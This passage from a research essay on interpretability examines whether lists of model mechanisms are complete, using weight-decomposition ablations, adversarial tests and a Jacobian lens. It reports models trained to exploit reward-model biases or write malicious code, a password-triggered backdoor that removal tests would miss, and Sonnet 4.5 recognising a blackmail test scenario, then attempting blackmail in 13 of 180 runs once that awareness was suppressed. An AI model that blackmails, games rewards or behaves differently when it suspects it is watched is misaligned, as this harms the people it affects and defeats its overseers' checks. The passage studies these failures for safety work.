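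Long windows also require a lot of computation. To connect the decision to take money from B with the sentence that defined B 500 tokens earlier, the dictionary would need 500 vectors of 5,000 numbers each as input, or 2.5 million numbers per example. The same procedure would also look different whenever the gap between the two sentences changed. These dictionaries are therefore better suited to entries whose meaning depends on recent text than to procedures that run through a whole document.

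A temporal list would be complete if it had an entry for every dependence between tokens that affects what the model does. The resampling experiments described earlier could help check this. If deleting a sentence changes the model's answers and no entry connects that sentence to later text, the list is incomplete.

### Testing whether a list is complete

Any of these lists is complete if the parts it leaves out make no difference to the behaviour in question. The most direct test is to remove or alter everything that isn't on the list and run the model. Bushnaq and colleagues did this with VPD. The last column shows what fraction of its training compute the original model had used when it first reached the same loss as the altered model.

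| What remains of the model | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, without Δ | 2.72 | 82% |
| Random amounts of the unimportant ones missing | 2.84 | 27% |
| Each subcomponent scaled by its importance | 2.99 | 9% |

The full set of subcomponents is therefore close to complete on ordinary text, but the short list meant to explain each token is much less complete.

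The adversarial test gave worse results. An optimiser chose how much of each unimportant subcomponent to remove in order to change the output most. The KL divergence from the original output was 0.83 after 20 optimisation steps, 3.8 after 80 and 40 after 320. The optimiser can exploit random interference among inactive circuits, so these failures need not come from hidden mechanisms. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know how much robustness a faithful decomposition needs, and think that requiring full robustness would exclude some good decompositions.

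One advantage of decomposing weights is that Δ is a fixed set of numbers that a developer could delete from the model, while the part of an activation that a dictionary misses changes with every input. But every removal test still depends on the inputs the researchers run. If a model misbehaves only when its input contains a certain password, the subcomponents responsible have no effect on other text, so the importance network marks them as unimportant and removing them changes nothing. Searching for unusual inputs as well as damaging removals would strengthen the test, but it still couldn't cover every input.

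The equivalent test for circuits is to cut all the unlisted connections together, since testing them separately would miss weak connections that add up. For the J-space, the test is to hold its contents fixed and see whether a behaviour persists. The J-space failed this kind of test on the Spanish passage when the task was to continue writing, so a list that is complete for answering questions about a text can still be incomplete for continuing it.

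Removal tests don't show whether a person would understand the entries. To test that, one team could plant behaviours in a model and give another team only the list. The share of planted behaviours that the second team finds would measure the combined coverage of the dictionary, the labels and the search.

### Safety arguments without a complete list

A developer might reply that a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use) has never needed a complete list. The developer could instead name the dangers that matter, build a detector for each, test the detectors on models with planted behaviour, and monitor the deployed model. This approach is close to what Barez and colleagues call pragmatic interpretability, and the Jacobian lens provides some evidence for it.

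Gurnee and colleagues examined two models that developers had trained to misbehave. One was trained to exploit the biases of the systems that scored its answers, and the lens showed "reward" and "bias". The other tended to write malicious code, and the lens showed "secretly" and "trick".

Although the lens covers a small part of the model's activity, it also revealed a tendency that nobody had planted. When Sonnet 4.5 faced a blackmail scenario like the one described earlier, words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the J-space early in the prompt. After the researchers removed the directions for these and related words, the share of runs in which the model said it was in a test fell from 71 per cent to 3 per cent, and the number in which it attempted blackmail rose from none to 13 out of 180.

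Results like these are a good reason to use targeted detectors, but they are weaker evidence that a model has no other dangers. Suppose a detector finds the planted behaviour in all 20 models of a test. If future dangers were further draws from the same population as the planted ones, we could conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the detector would miss fewer than 14 per cent of them. That bound doesn't apply to a danger nobody thought to plant, because nothing connects it with the 20 examples. The blackmail experiment has the same limit, because the researchers already knew that awareness of being tested can hide misbehaviour and used that knowledge to choose which words to remove.

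Planted behaviour may also be easier to find than a habit like the one in the payments example. If developers train a model to pursue a goal they can describe in words, the model may represent the goal in words too. The payments habit may never have been represented that way, and long training could make it automatic. Researchers could test this by training that habit into a model without stating its purpose and checking at intervals whether the lens still shows anything. If the signal faded while the habit remained, a detector that worked on newly planted behaviour would give false reassurance about older habits.
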